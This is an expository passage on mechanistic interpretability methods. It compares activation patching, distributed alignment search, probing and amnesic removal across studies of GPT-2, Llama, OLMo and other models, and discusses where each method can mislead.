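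This is also why an intervention at layer 0 can change a running state once the model has written it down. The experimenter edits the digit in the text, deletes everything the model wrote after it, and lets the model continue from there. Without the deletion, the later text would still contain results based on the old value.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, did this with Qwen-2.5-1.5B after training it to multiply long numbers step by step. In one example, the model multiplies 8493 by 7. It starts with 3 × 7 = 21, so it writes the digit 1 and carries 2. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, the model used the new value in the next step, as a program would use a variable. It computed 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 63 + 2 = 65, and its final product was 59471 instead of 59451.

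Editing an intermediate value doesn't change the result if the model has another way to get it. When a model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product, apparently because it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1. Such shortcuts were the most common reason edits failed. Edits succeeded more often on a second task, finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers.

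In ordinary reasoning, a model can also go back to the question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how often a model still reaches the right answer after an error is inserted into its reasoning. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B-IT had solved correctly in several steps, corrupted one step, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. The edit led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school maths problems), 22.3% on MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). On GSM8K, the model usually continued to the right answer without mentioning the error. It could still read the question and the earlier steps, so it had enough information to recompute what the edit had changed.

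Jia and Mu attribute the differences to difficulty and conclude that the type of edit matters very little, but their results suggest that it matters more in some tasks. They edited numbers or operators on GSM8K but mostly inserted false statements on the other two sets. On the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, editing numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases, while false statements did so in less than a quarter. Changing a number replaces the value that the next calculation needs, whereas a false statement may leave that value intact.

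A model may give a wrong answer after an edit without having used the edited step in its calculation. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mainly follows any text that explicitly states an answer, even if the earlier steps lead to a different one. Deleting everything after the edit removes the original conclusion, but some of Jia and Mu's edits themselves state a wrong answer, which the model could be repeating.

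## Searching each layer for the subspace that holds one variable

Most of the swaps in language models described so far replaced whole vectors, which can hold several variables, so a changed answer doesn't show which variable was responsible. Suppose a model is adding 4 + 2 + 8, and an experimenter replaces one of its vectors with the corresponding vector from a run on 1 + 9 + 6. If the answer changes from 14 to 18, the first two numbers must have come from the second run, because 1 + 9 + 8 = 18. But the vector might have held their sum, 10, or the 1 and 9 separately.

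Researchers try to distinguish these cases by swapping only part of the vector. If the vector holds 1 and 9 separately, some subspace should contain the 1 alone, and swapping that subspace should give 1 + 2 + 8 = 11. If the model has kept only the sum, no such subspace exists. Researchers therefore use DAS to look for a subspace for each hypothesised variable, one layer at a time, and compare the IIA scores.

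### Adding three numbers in GPT-2 Small

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, in prompts of the form X+Y+Z=, until it made no mistakes. They then searched for seven quantities. In the example above, each predicts a different answer:

| Quantity taken from the source | Predicted answer |
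|---|---|
| X | 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 |
| Y | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 |
| X + Y | 10 + 8 = 18 |
| Y + Z | 4 + 15 = 19 |
| X + Z | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| X + Y + Z | 16 |

At each of the 12 layers, they trained DAS to find a subspace for each quantity. The search covered all six token positions together, which gives 6 × 768 = 4,608 dimensions, and the swap replaced a subspace of 64, 128 or 256 of them. The size of the subspace made little difference.

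Up to layer 4, Pîslar and colleagues could move X, Y and Z separately. This changed gradually between layers 4 and 11, where Z and the sum X + Y transferred better than the other partial quantities, but none transferred reliably. They suggest that X + Y did better than the other two pairs because of token order, since the model can read X but not Z when it processes Y. At layer 11, they could move only the total.

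At layer 11, the six searches other than the one for the total fail, which is evidence that the model has finished adding. The total's success there is not evidence by itself, because the total transferred perfectly at every layer. Replacing a whole layer always produces the source's answer, and the search for the total shows only that replacing 256 of the 4,608 dimensions is enough.

Similarly, a high score for X + Y is evidence of addition only where X and Y no longer transfer separately. At layer 0, the model hasn't added anything yet, but swapping the tokens for X and Y still gives the answer predicted for X + Y. The embeddings of ten numbers differ along at most nine directions, so 18 dimensions are enough to swap both tokens, and the smallest subspace searched had 64.

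The scores in the middle layers are harder to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis that predicts 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. They propose that the model is at different stages of the sum for different inputs. To test this at layer 7, they ran swaps between all 1,000 possible inputs. They then assigned as many inputs as they could to a hypothesis while keeping swaps among those inputs successful at a chosen rate. Combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than any single hypothesis when the required rate was 90% to 100%, but not when it was 80%. On a second task, evaluating short logical expressions, one combination covered 88% of the 64 inputs without a failed swap, while each hypothesis in it covered less than half.

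This procedure chooses the inputs after seeing which swaps worked, so it could find similar groups even if the model treated every sum alike but the rotation was slightly wrong for some of them.

### A benchmark for methods and layers

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares DAS with other ways of choosing what to swap. Some of its tests use multiple-choice questions, with the hypothesis that a model first works out the position of the right option and then fetches its letter. Suppose the right answer to the target question is the fourth option, D, and the right answer to a source question with different letters is the second option, L. Copying the position from the source to the target should make the model answer B, the letter of the target's second option, while copying the letter should make it answer L.

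They tested five methods. The simplest swaps the whole vector. Three others train a mask to select from a fixed set of units, which are single neurons, principal components (the directions in which vectors vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The fifth method, DAS, learns its own directions. The table shows each method's IIA in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns are for school science questions.

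| What the swap replaces | Answer's position | Answer's letter | Country a city is in | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 74 (84) | 88 (99) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 69 (82) | 85 (100) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 84 (100) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 74 (94) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
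| Whole vector | 47 (72) | 68 (100) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

Across all the tasks and models, DAS had the best average in every comparison but one. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since only DAS learns its directions from the hypothesis. Autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons, although researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful units.

For the answer's letter, swapping the whole vector was right every time in its best layer, slightly ahead of DAS, but it did poorly on average across layers because the position and the letter often move together. The main advantage of DAS is that it can separate the two in more layers.

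However, a high average over layers isn't always a good sign. If a model holds the answer's position only in its middle layers, an accurate method should score low everywhere else. A method that can make the swap work even in layers where the model doesn't use the variable would get a higher average.

All the methods had trouble with the carried 1. When a model adds 17 + 25, replacing the carried 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change its answer from 42 to 32. In Gemma-2 2B, the scores were no better than chance. Llama did somewhat better, perhaps because its tokeniser keeps multi-digit numbers whole. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that a linear subspace can't isolate.

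### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that DAS can find a direction that changes the answer even though the model doesn't normally use it. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers h = (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = −2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries x to the output. The first number, h₁, varies with x but is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is dormant because it is always zero.

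Suppose we now swap along the direction v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which has no h₃ component. The target has x = 1, so its hidden vector is (1, 0, 1). The source has x = 5, so its hidden vector is (5, 0, 5).

1. Along v, the source is (5 − 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 further than the target.
2. Adding 2.83v to the target's vector gives (3, −2, 1).
3. The output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

The network gives the source's answer even though h₃ still holds the target's 1. The disconnected h₁ supplies the difference between the two runs, and the dormant h₂ passes it to the output. Swapping either one alone would not change the output.

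Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real model, GPT-2 Small. In one of their prompts, Mary and John go to a store, John gives away a bottle of milk, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They trained DAS to find one direction that encodes which name came first, so that a swap would make the model answer "John". They did this in the residual stream at the last token and again inside a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. They then repeated each swap without the direction's disconnected part, which later weights ignore.

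| What the swap replaces | Fall in the logit difference | Preferred name flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward block: without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward block: all activations | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

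A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name. In the feed-forward block, the swap along one direction had a sizeable effect, but replacing all the activations did not. The one-direction swap must therefore work through a mixture of activations from the two runs that doesn't occur in either run. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects, which suggests that the model uses that direction.

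Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on a block with random weights and added the resulting change to the real block's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. They conclude that its success depends less on what the block computes than on the block's position in the model. Attention heads below the block write the order of the names into the residual stream, and heads above it read that information. The block's internal activations vary with the order because the block reads the same stream. These activations also have four times as many dimensions as the stream, so some combination of them can add almost any vector to it. DAS only has to combine a direction that varies with the order and one that changes the stream, so Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common.

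They found it for stored facts too. For 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL, DAS directions inside feed-forward blocks could change which fact the model recalled, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction. They also prove that each such swap is equivalent to a rank-one edit of the block's weights, the kind ROME makes. This might explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing found little, because the edit may activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

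### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). (Geiger also co-wrote the published version of the paper they were answering.) They consider these results ordinary facts about distributed representations. The vectors that real inputs produce usually vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a useful direction may well have a disconnected part.

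They also object that a search has failed if the direction it finds flips the answer in 4.2% of cases, since their own searches often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the order of the names and three read it, so a swap in one component may matter without flipping the answer. The objection is also weaker for the stored facts, where the swaps did change the answer. But DAS fitted a separate direction to each pair of those facts, and Makelov and colleagues themselves expect the problem to be worst when DAS overfits a small dataset.

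The most specific objection is that the test can reject a correct answer. Wu and colleagues apply it to h₃, which is obviously the right thing to swap in the three-number network. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, −0.4, 0.2), and the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5.

That result depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. An ordinary swap along one direction uses a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the gap larger, but by their own definition it removes the gap:

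| Direction | Full direction | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

After rescaling, h₃ passes the test, but so does the dormant pathway. The network outputs a single number, so the output depends on only one direction of the hidden vector, and swapping along that direction always transfers the whole output. The example is too small to show whether the test works, so the evidence has to come from GPT-2.

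The two sides also want a search to answer different questions. One is whether a direction can steer the model, and the feed-forward direction is a real but weak discovery of that kind. The other is where the model normally keeps the order of the names. Swapping all the block's activations failed, which is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally keep the order there.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, where all the information at a given position passes through the edited vector. This probably makes the problem less likely but doesn't exclude it, since the problem also occurs in the three-number network, where nothing bypasses the hidden layer. The GPT-2 addition study and most of the benchmark searched the residual stream.

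### Vectors the network never produces

Every input to the three-number network gives a hidden vector of the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces the patched vector (3, −2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, shows that such vectors are common. Suppose the natural vectors for one class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. A convex shape contains every such recombination of its points only if it is a box with its sides along the axes.

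They also measured this in language models, where patched vectors were further from the natural ones than a natural comparison sample was. This held whether they added an average difference between two conditions, rebuilt vectors with a sparse autoencoder, or used Boundless DAS. A whole-vector transplant avoids the problem at the patched cell because the source run produced that vector, but its combination with the vectors at other positions may still be new.

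An unnatural vector can be harmless. The later weights may cancel the unnatural part, or a later layer may use only the sign of some coordinate, so a swap that changes its size but not its sign has no effect. An unnatural vector doesn't undermine a claim about which directions affect the answer, but it could undermine a claim about how an individual weight contributes.

In other cases, the patched vector gives the expected answer by an abnormal route. Grant, Han and colleagues construct a small network that outputs class A if any of three units is active. One of these units computes

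h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

and is active only if the result is positive. The natural vectors for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). None of them activates this unit. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The other two units stay inactive. The network answers A as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that no natural input activates.

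The same patch can have side effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant, Han and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, which depends on a number from the context. Natural vectors lead to C only when that number exceeds 1.25, but the patched vector leads to C from 0.75. An experimenter who tested only contexts where the number is below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

They address this by adding a penalty that keeps the patched vector close to natural vectors with the intended values, as Grant also did when aligning different networks. In the three-number network, the natural vector for 5 is (5, 0, 5), and swapping along (1, 0, 1)/√2 produces exactly this vector. The penalty would therefore favour this direction over the one that uses the dormant h₂. The direction still includes h₁, but this is harmless because h₁ is disconnected.

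Adding a small penalty to a published Boundless DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model made the patched vectors more natural without lowering IIA. In simulated data with ten classes, training on the penalty alone reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained this way also worked better on classes left out of training. Across 30 searches, greater distance during training was associated with lower accuracy on new classes and explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy.

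Grant, Han and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty has limits. Shorter distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't eliminate them, and the penalty discourages harmless departures as well as harmful ones. It also requires natural examples with the right combination of values, and the language-model dataset contained so few that the researchers had to generate more.

### How flexible should the map be?

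DAS normally uses a rotation, which preserves angles, so it can isolate a variable perfectly only if the other variables lie at right angles to it. Suppose a network stores a count along (1, 0) and a phase along (0.8, 0.6). A source with count 5 and phase 1 has the vector (5.8, 0.6), and a target with count 2 and phase 0 has the vector (2, 0). Swapping along (1, 0) gives (5.8, 0), which is a count of 5.8 instead of 5, because the swap also copies part of the phase. A general linear map can recover the count as h₁ − (4/3)h₂ and the phase as h₂/0.6, so it can change the target's count from 2 to exactly 5 without changing its phase.

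Using a general linear map instead of a rotation can change the result of a search. In the GRUs trained on the Same-Object counting task, a rotation had given an IIA of only 0.37 for the count, but Grant and colleagues reached 0.99 with a general linear map. A researcher who tried only rotations might have concluded that these networks had no variable for the count. The higher score could mean that the networks store the count in directions that aren't orthogonal to those holding other information, but a general linear map also has more freedom to fit the training swaps.

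Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the choice of invertible map, some map will align any network with any algorithm for the same task, so that every swap gives the predicted answer. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different hidden vectors, that every possible output can come from some hidden vector at each layer, and that the network solves the task and has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

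The map can act roughly like a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden vector, the map's coordinates can identify both the source and the target. A swap recombines these coordinates into a point that no ordinary run reaches, and the inverse map can send that point to any hidden vector that gives the desired answer. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

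Their map was an invertible neural network. They first trained small three-layer networks to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With a rotation, scores for the intermediate comparisons fell sharply at the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments, but with the non-linear map they were close to perfect at every layer. The drop therefore reflected the limits of what a rotation could find. The non-linear map even scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

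Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models on sentences like those about John and Mary. The hypothesised variable was whether the two names appear in the same order both times. In a 410-million-parameter model, a large enough non-linear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, and even before training began, although the model only started to learn the task at about step 3,000. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues could find no formal justification for that impression. A linear map's IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

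The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. For one hypothesis about the matching task, that the network copies the first item, IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map. More importantly, IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested the language-model map on names it hadn't seen in training. Testing on new names, and on models that can't do the task, would therefore expose much of this overfitting. Researchers could also report how IIA changes with the map's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh one against the other.

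Another response is to allow only linear maps unless there is a specific reason to do otherwise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the choice of map to which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. They know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, though some variables need more than one linear dimension. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can store the symbols in "onion" representations that no linear subspace separates. Mueller and colleagues mention the same type of representation as a possible reason their searches for the carried 1 failed.

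## Information that can be read from a layer but is not used there

DAS learns from what happens when it changes a vector, while a probe only reads the vector to predict a variable. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the vector and p gives a probability for each value of the variable. Training adjusts only W and b, and the score is the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of training.

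### What a probe score shows

A high score shows that a single matrix can extract the variable from the vectors. But the model may not have computed the variable, and later layers may not use it.

In a control task, researchers train the same probe on labels that carry no real information, such as shuffled ones. If the probe still does well, its score reflects memorisation or a leak between training and test data. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained probes to tell AI-written German texts from human-written ones, and they performed at chance when the labels were shuffled. In a second control, on short chat messages, a probe given only the average of the text's embeddings did about as well as probes in deep layers, and so did a classifier given only word frequencies. The vocabulary already separates the two kinds of text, so a high score deep in the network doesn't show that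 the model has computed anything about authorship.

Another control uses an untrained network. In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) trained probes to recognise four emotions from the activity of audio encoders. Even when the encoder's weights were random, the probes were typically right 38–60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They therefore counted only the improvement over the random-weight accuracy.

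Low probe scores are also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read (*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026). Li and colleagues describe a permutation model from which no linear probe could read the parity, even though every arrangement of the objects has one.

### Removing what a probe finds

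To test whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers can delete it. In amnesic probing, they project the vector onto the space at right angles to the probe's direction w:

h_new = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), h_new is (−0.5, 0.5). The dot product of h_new and w is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the information, with patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

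Deleting any direction may do some damage, so the test needs a comparison with random directions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this comparison on two-layer transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the last one still open. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of the number of open brackets correlated with the true number at 0.67, but removing the directions the probe used didn't lower accuracy. Removing a few directions for another readable variable, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, also had almost no effect, while removing the same number of random directions did substantial harm. By contrast, blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points,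 compared with one point for a random link.

Singh found the opposite in one-layer models, perhaps because the tasks differ. Singh's models had to predict whether a closing bracket was allowed, which depends on the number of open brackets. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the model closed the right kind of bracket, which that number doesn't determine.

The models may still make some use of these directions. Interventions on queries and keys suggested that the directions help attention in the second layer find the right bracket. The probes read vectors from that same layer, and if the directions were removed after its attention step, the removal came too late to affect which bracket attention found.

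A model can also use only part of the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranks the features once by their alignment with a probe and once by their influence on the output. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output much more often than removing the same number of features that ranked high only on probe alignment.

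### Four combinations

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied one 12-layer vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes. They found all four combinations of whether a variable is readable and whether a swap has an effect. The model treats each patch of an image as a token and predicts the count from an extra summary token. Attention runs in both directions.

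| | Swap changes the count | Swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Summary token, final layers | Summary token, middle layers; object patches, final layers |
| Barely readable | Object patches, middle layers | Summary token, early layers |

In the surprising bottom-left case, the source image had a square and a rectangle, and the target image had only the square. Replacing the target's vector for the square with the source's in the middle layers changed the model's count from 1 to 2. The square's vector must therefore contain something about the rest of the image, yet probes recovered little of the count from such vectors.

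The probe's task is harder than the swap's, though, because the probe must identify the exact count from ten options, while the swap only needs to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. In images with more objects, swaps often moved the count only part of the way, which suggests that these vectors carry a rough signal.

Object patches have no effect at the very end because only the summary token enters the prediction. The summary token in the middle layers is a better example of information that can be read but has no effect. Probes there were right more than 90% of the time, but later layers could still read the target's patches and overwrite the swapped-in information.

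### Post-training and the readout

Laubrock mainly asked whether post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, changes what a model represents or how it turns those representations into an answer. The study covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions. Laubrock gave each model a text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it.

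Laubrock scored both probes and answers by d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology that is zero at chance and negative if human texts get the higher "AI" scores. At a d′ of 1, a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text about 76% of the time. Probes two thirds of the way up the network had a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. On the same plain prompt, the post-trained models' answers had a d′ between −1.01 and 0.68. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average.

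To locate this change, Laubrock swapped hidden states between a base model and its fine-tuned version while both read the same prompt. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the hidden states can be swapped without conversion. The experiment used 238 textbook summaries and two 32-layer models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Each swap replaced the hidden states at one group of positions in one of 12 layers. The table gives the d′ of the answers after swaps at layer 16, except for the OLMo 2 ranges, which cover all 12 tested layers.

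| Model receiving the vectors | No swap | Text swapped | Positions after the text swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

From layer 14 on, swapping the vectors at the text had no effect in either model. The positions after the text, which hold the question and the answer cue, carried the difference. In Apertus, swapping the text vectors transferred 22–64% of the difference at various layers up to 12. In OLMo 2, swapping them transferred nothing at any layer, but the instruction before the text carried about a third to a half of the difference at some layers between 6 and 12.

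The models may still use the text vectors after layer 14, despite the null result. Both runs read the same text, so their text vectors contain much the same information about it, and a probe trained on one version's text vectors worked nearly as well on the other's. Swapping vectors that agree can't change the answer, however much the model relies on them. The null result therefore concerns the effect of fine-tuning, not authorship. Laubrock adds that by layer 16 the later positions have already read the receiving model's own text vectors in lower layers.

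The positive results also have a weakness. The fine-tuned vectors pushed the Apertus base model to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's own −0.04. When a model performs near chance, a small disturbance can reorder the texts, so some of this shift may be a side effect of mixing two models.

A second task avoids that problem. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes at the last position separated true from false perfectly in every base model. Yet the OLMo 2 base model's answers scored only 0.80, and those of Apertus −0.88. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible score. In OLMo 2, the fine-tuned vectors at the statement alone transferred 82% of this improvement at layer 12, 33% at layer 16 and none from layer 20 onward. Testing only layer 20 would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning had not changed the statement's representation.

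Laubrock also added 1,994 correctly labelled news texts to a sample of OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. Training on this mix raised the answers' d′ on unseen news texts from −0.30 to 4.28, while probe results at the text positions hardly changed. On chat messages, the same training lowered d′ from 0.04 to −0.58. A probe trained on news also labels chat messages backwards, so the model apparently learned to use a signal that was already readable, even on texts where that signal misleads.

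### Intonation that a model hears but underuses

Peng and Nuchged studied four models that take speech as input: Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio. One of their tests uses recordings of near-identical sentences spoken as a question or as a statement ("He is on the lilo"). They measured how often a model recognised a question from the transcript alone, from the recording, and from a transcript with the note "(asking a question)". They then computed

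share used = (recording − transcript) / (transcript with note − transcript)

| Model | Information a linear probe extracts (at most 1 bit) | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 36% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.41 ± 0.19 | 31% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 0.23 ± 0.28 | 30% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1.00 | 0% |

DeSTA is the clearest case of underuse. A probe on a late layer at the answer position separates questions from statements perfectly, but the model answers "statement" for every recording. Peng and Nuchged base their verdict on the other three models on a different measure. They apply each model's unembedding matrix to its late-layer vectors, which ranks most questions above most statements. They acknowledge that the information is weaker than this ranking suggests. Only a quarter to two fifths of a bit is available, so using about a third of the range may be close to the best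 these models could do.

They then swapped the vector at the answer position between a question and a statement. At a late layer, the swap moved the log-odds of "question" in the expected direction every time. When the source was a question, the shift was 1.15 in Qwen and 1.69 in Phi-4. As a control, they made the same swap after layer 1 in these two models, and the effect was about 0.00.

The control shows that writing a vector into this position doesn't by itself change the answer. But the control is weak because the two vectors are probably almost identical. The answer position holds the same token in both runs, and only one layer could have added information from the audio. Swapping vectors at a late layer between two recordings of the same class would be a stricter test.

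The late swap is also weak evidence that swapping made the model use a signal it had not been using. In Qwen, the swap came at layer 26 of 28, and a swap at the final position so near the output must largely reproduce the source run's answer. The shift therefore mostly shows that the model's output already differs between questions and statements.

Peng and Nuchged also swapped every position at the late layer. In Phi-4, this moved the log-odds towards "question" by 3.19 when the source was a question, but also by 1.65 when it was a statement. They take this as further evidence that the answer position is the one that matters. But replacing a whole layer should reproduce the source's output exactly, so it is more likely that the positions didn't line up because the recordings differ in length.

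Adding the average difference between questions and statements to the answer position raised the share of questions Qwen recognised from 14% to 100%. When large enough, such additions also made the model label some negative examples as positive, so they bias it towards one answer without making it better at telling positive from negative examples.

### When probes and patching seem to agree

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, found that models give simpler and less formal answers to requests that use hedges, tag questions and "we" in place of direct commands, phrasing that is more common among women. To find where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct encodes the phrasing, they used GPT-4 to write two versions of each request. Probes on the average vector were at chance at layer 0, 96.2% accurate at layer 1 and 98.8% accurate at layer 5, and they stayed above 96% through the last layer.

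For 1,034 pairs, they then replaced one version's activations with the other's, one layer at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched predictions. The divergence was about 6.4–6.6 at layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. They conclude that the two methods converge on the early layers.

Van Koevering and Field don't say which positions they replaced, or how they lined up prompts of different lengths. The pattern across layers gives some indication:

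| Positions replaced | Expected divergence |
|---|---|
| Only the last, with the same token in both prompts | Zero at the embeddings, rising towards the last layer |
| All | The same at every layer |
| Most, but not all | High in early layers, falling as information reaches the positions left alone |

The reported numbers fit the third row best. If that row is correct, the early plateau is the expected result of replacing nearly the whole input, including all wording differences unrelated to gender, and would appear with any two prompts.

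The methods also give conflicting results at layer 0, where patching has its largest effect but the probe performs at chance. The probe's score is odd because GPT-4 had added hedges and "we" to one version, so the average embedding should distinguish the two versions, as it did for Laubrock's texts. The score would make sense if the probe used only a final token that all the prompts share.

A divergence of 6.5 is also very large. It means the two predictions typically differ by a factor of more than 600 in the probability of the next token. A patch that only broke the model would also produce a high divergence. Van Koevering and Field don't report the divergence between the two unpatched prompts, which would show how much change to expect, or the effect of patching from an unrelated prompt.

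In the steering test, adding the probe's direction at layer 5 made the model's text more hesitant at moderate strength, but at higher strength the output became gibberish.

### Combining probes and swaps

Agreement between a probe and a swap is most convincing when both test the same variable at the same position. For the phrasing study, that would mean swapping only the component of the hidden state along the probe's direction, at stated positions, and checking whether the answers become as simple or formal as those to the other version. The size of the change would be compared with the unpatched difference between the two versions and with the effect of equally large edits along random directions.

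If either method finds nothing, the variable may be absent or unused, but there are other explanations:

| Null result | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|
| Low probe score | The variable has a non-linear form, or several positions hold it jointly |
| Removal has no effect | Another copy survives, or the model used the information in an earlier layer |
| Swap has no effect | Both runs hold the same information there, other positions have already copied the target's version, or they recompute it |

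The swap is therefore worth running even when the probe score is low, as the square's vector in the counting model shows. If a swap fails, a probe can help narrow down why. If the probe reads the source's value from the patched vector but the target's value from later positions, the patched vector contained the information, but it didn't reach those positions.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes hidden states from runs in which a model reasons step by step and patches them one at a time into runs in which it answers immediately. Only 17% of the states recovered the right answer in Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Linear probes then learned to predict from a state whether patching it in would work. These probes test whether the model can use a state, which in the looped transformers was not the same as whether the answer could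 be read from it.
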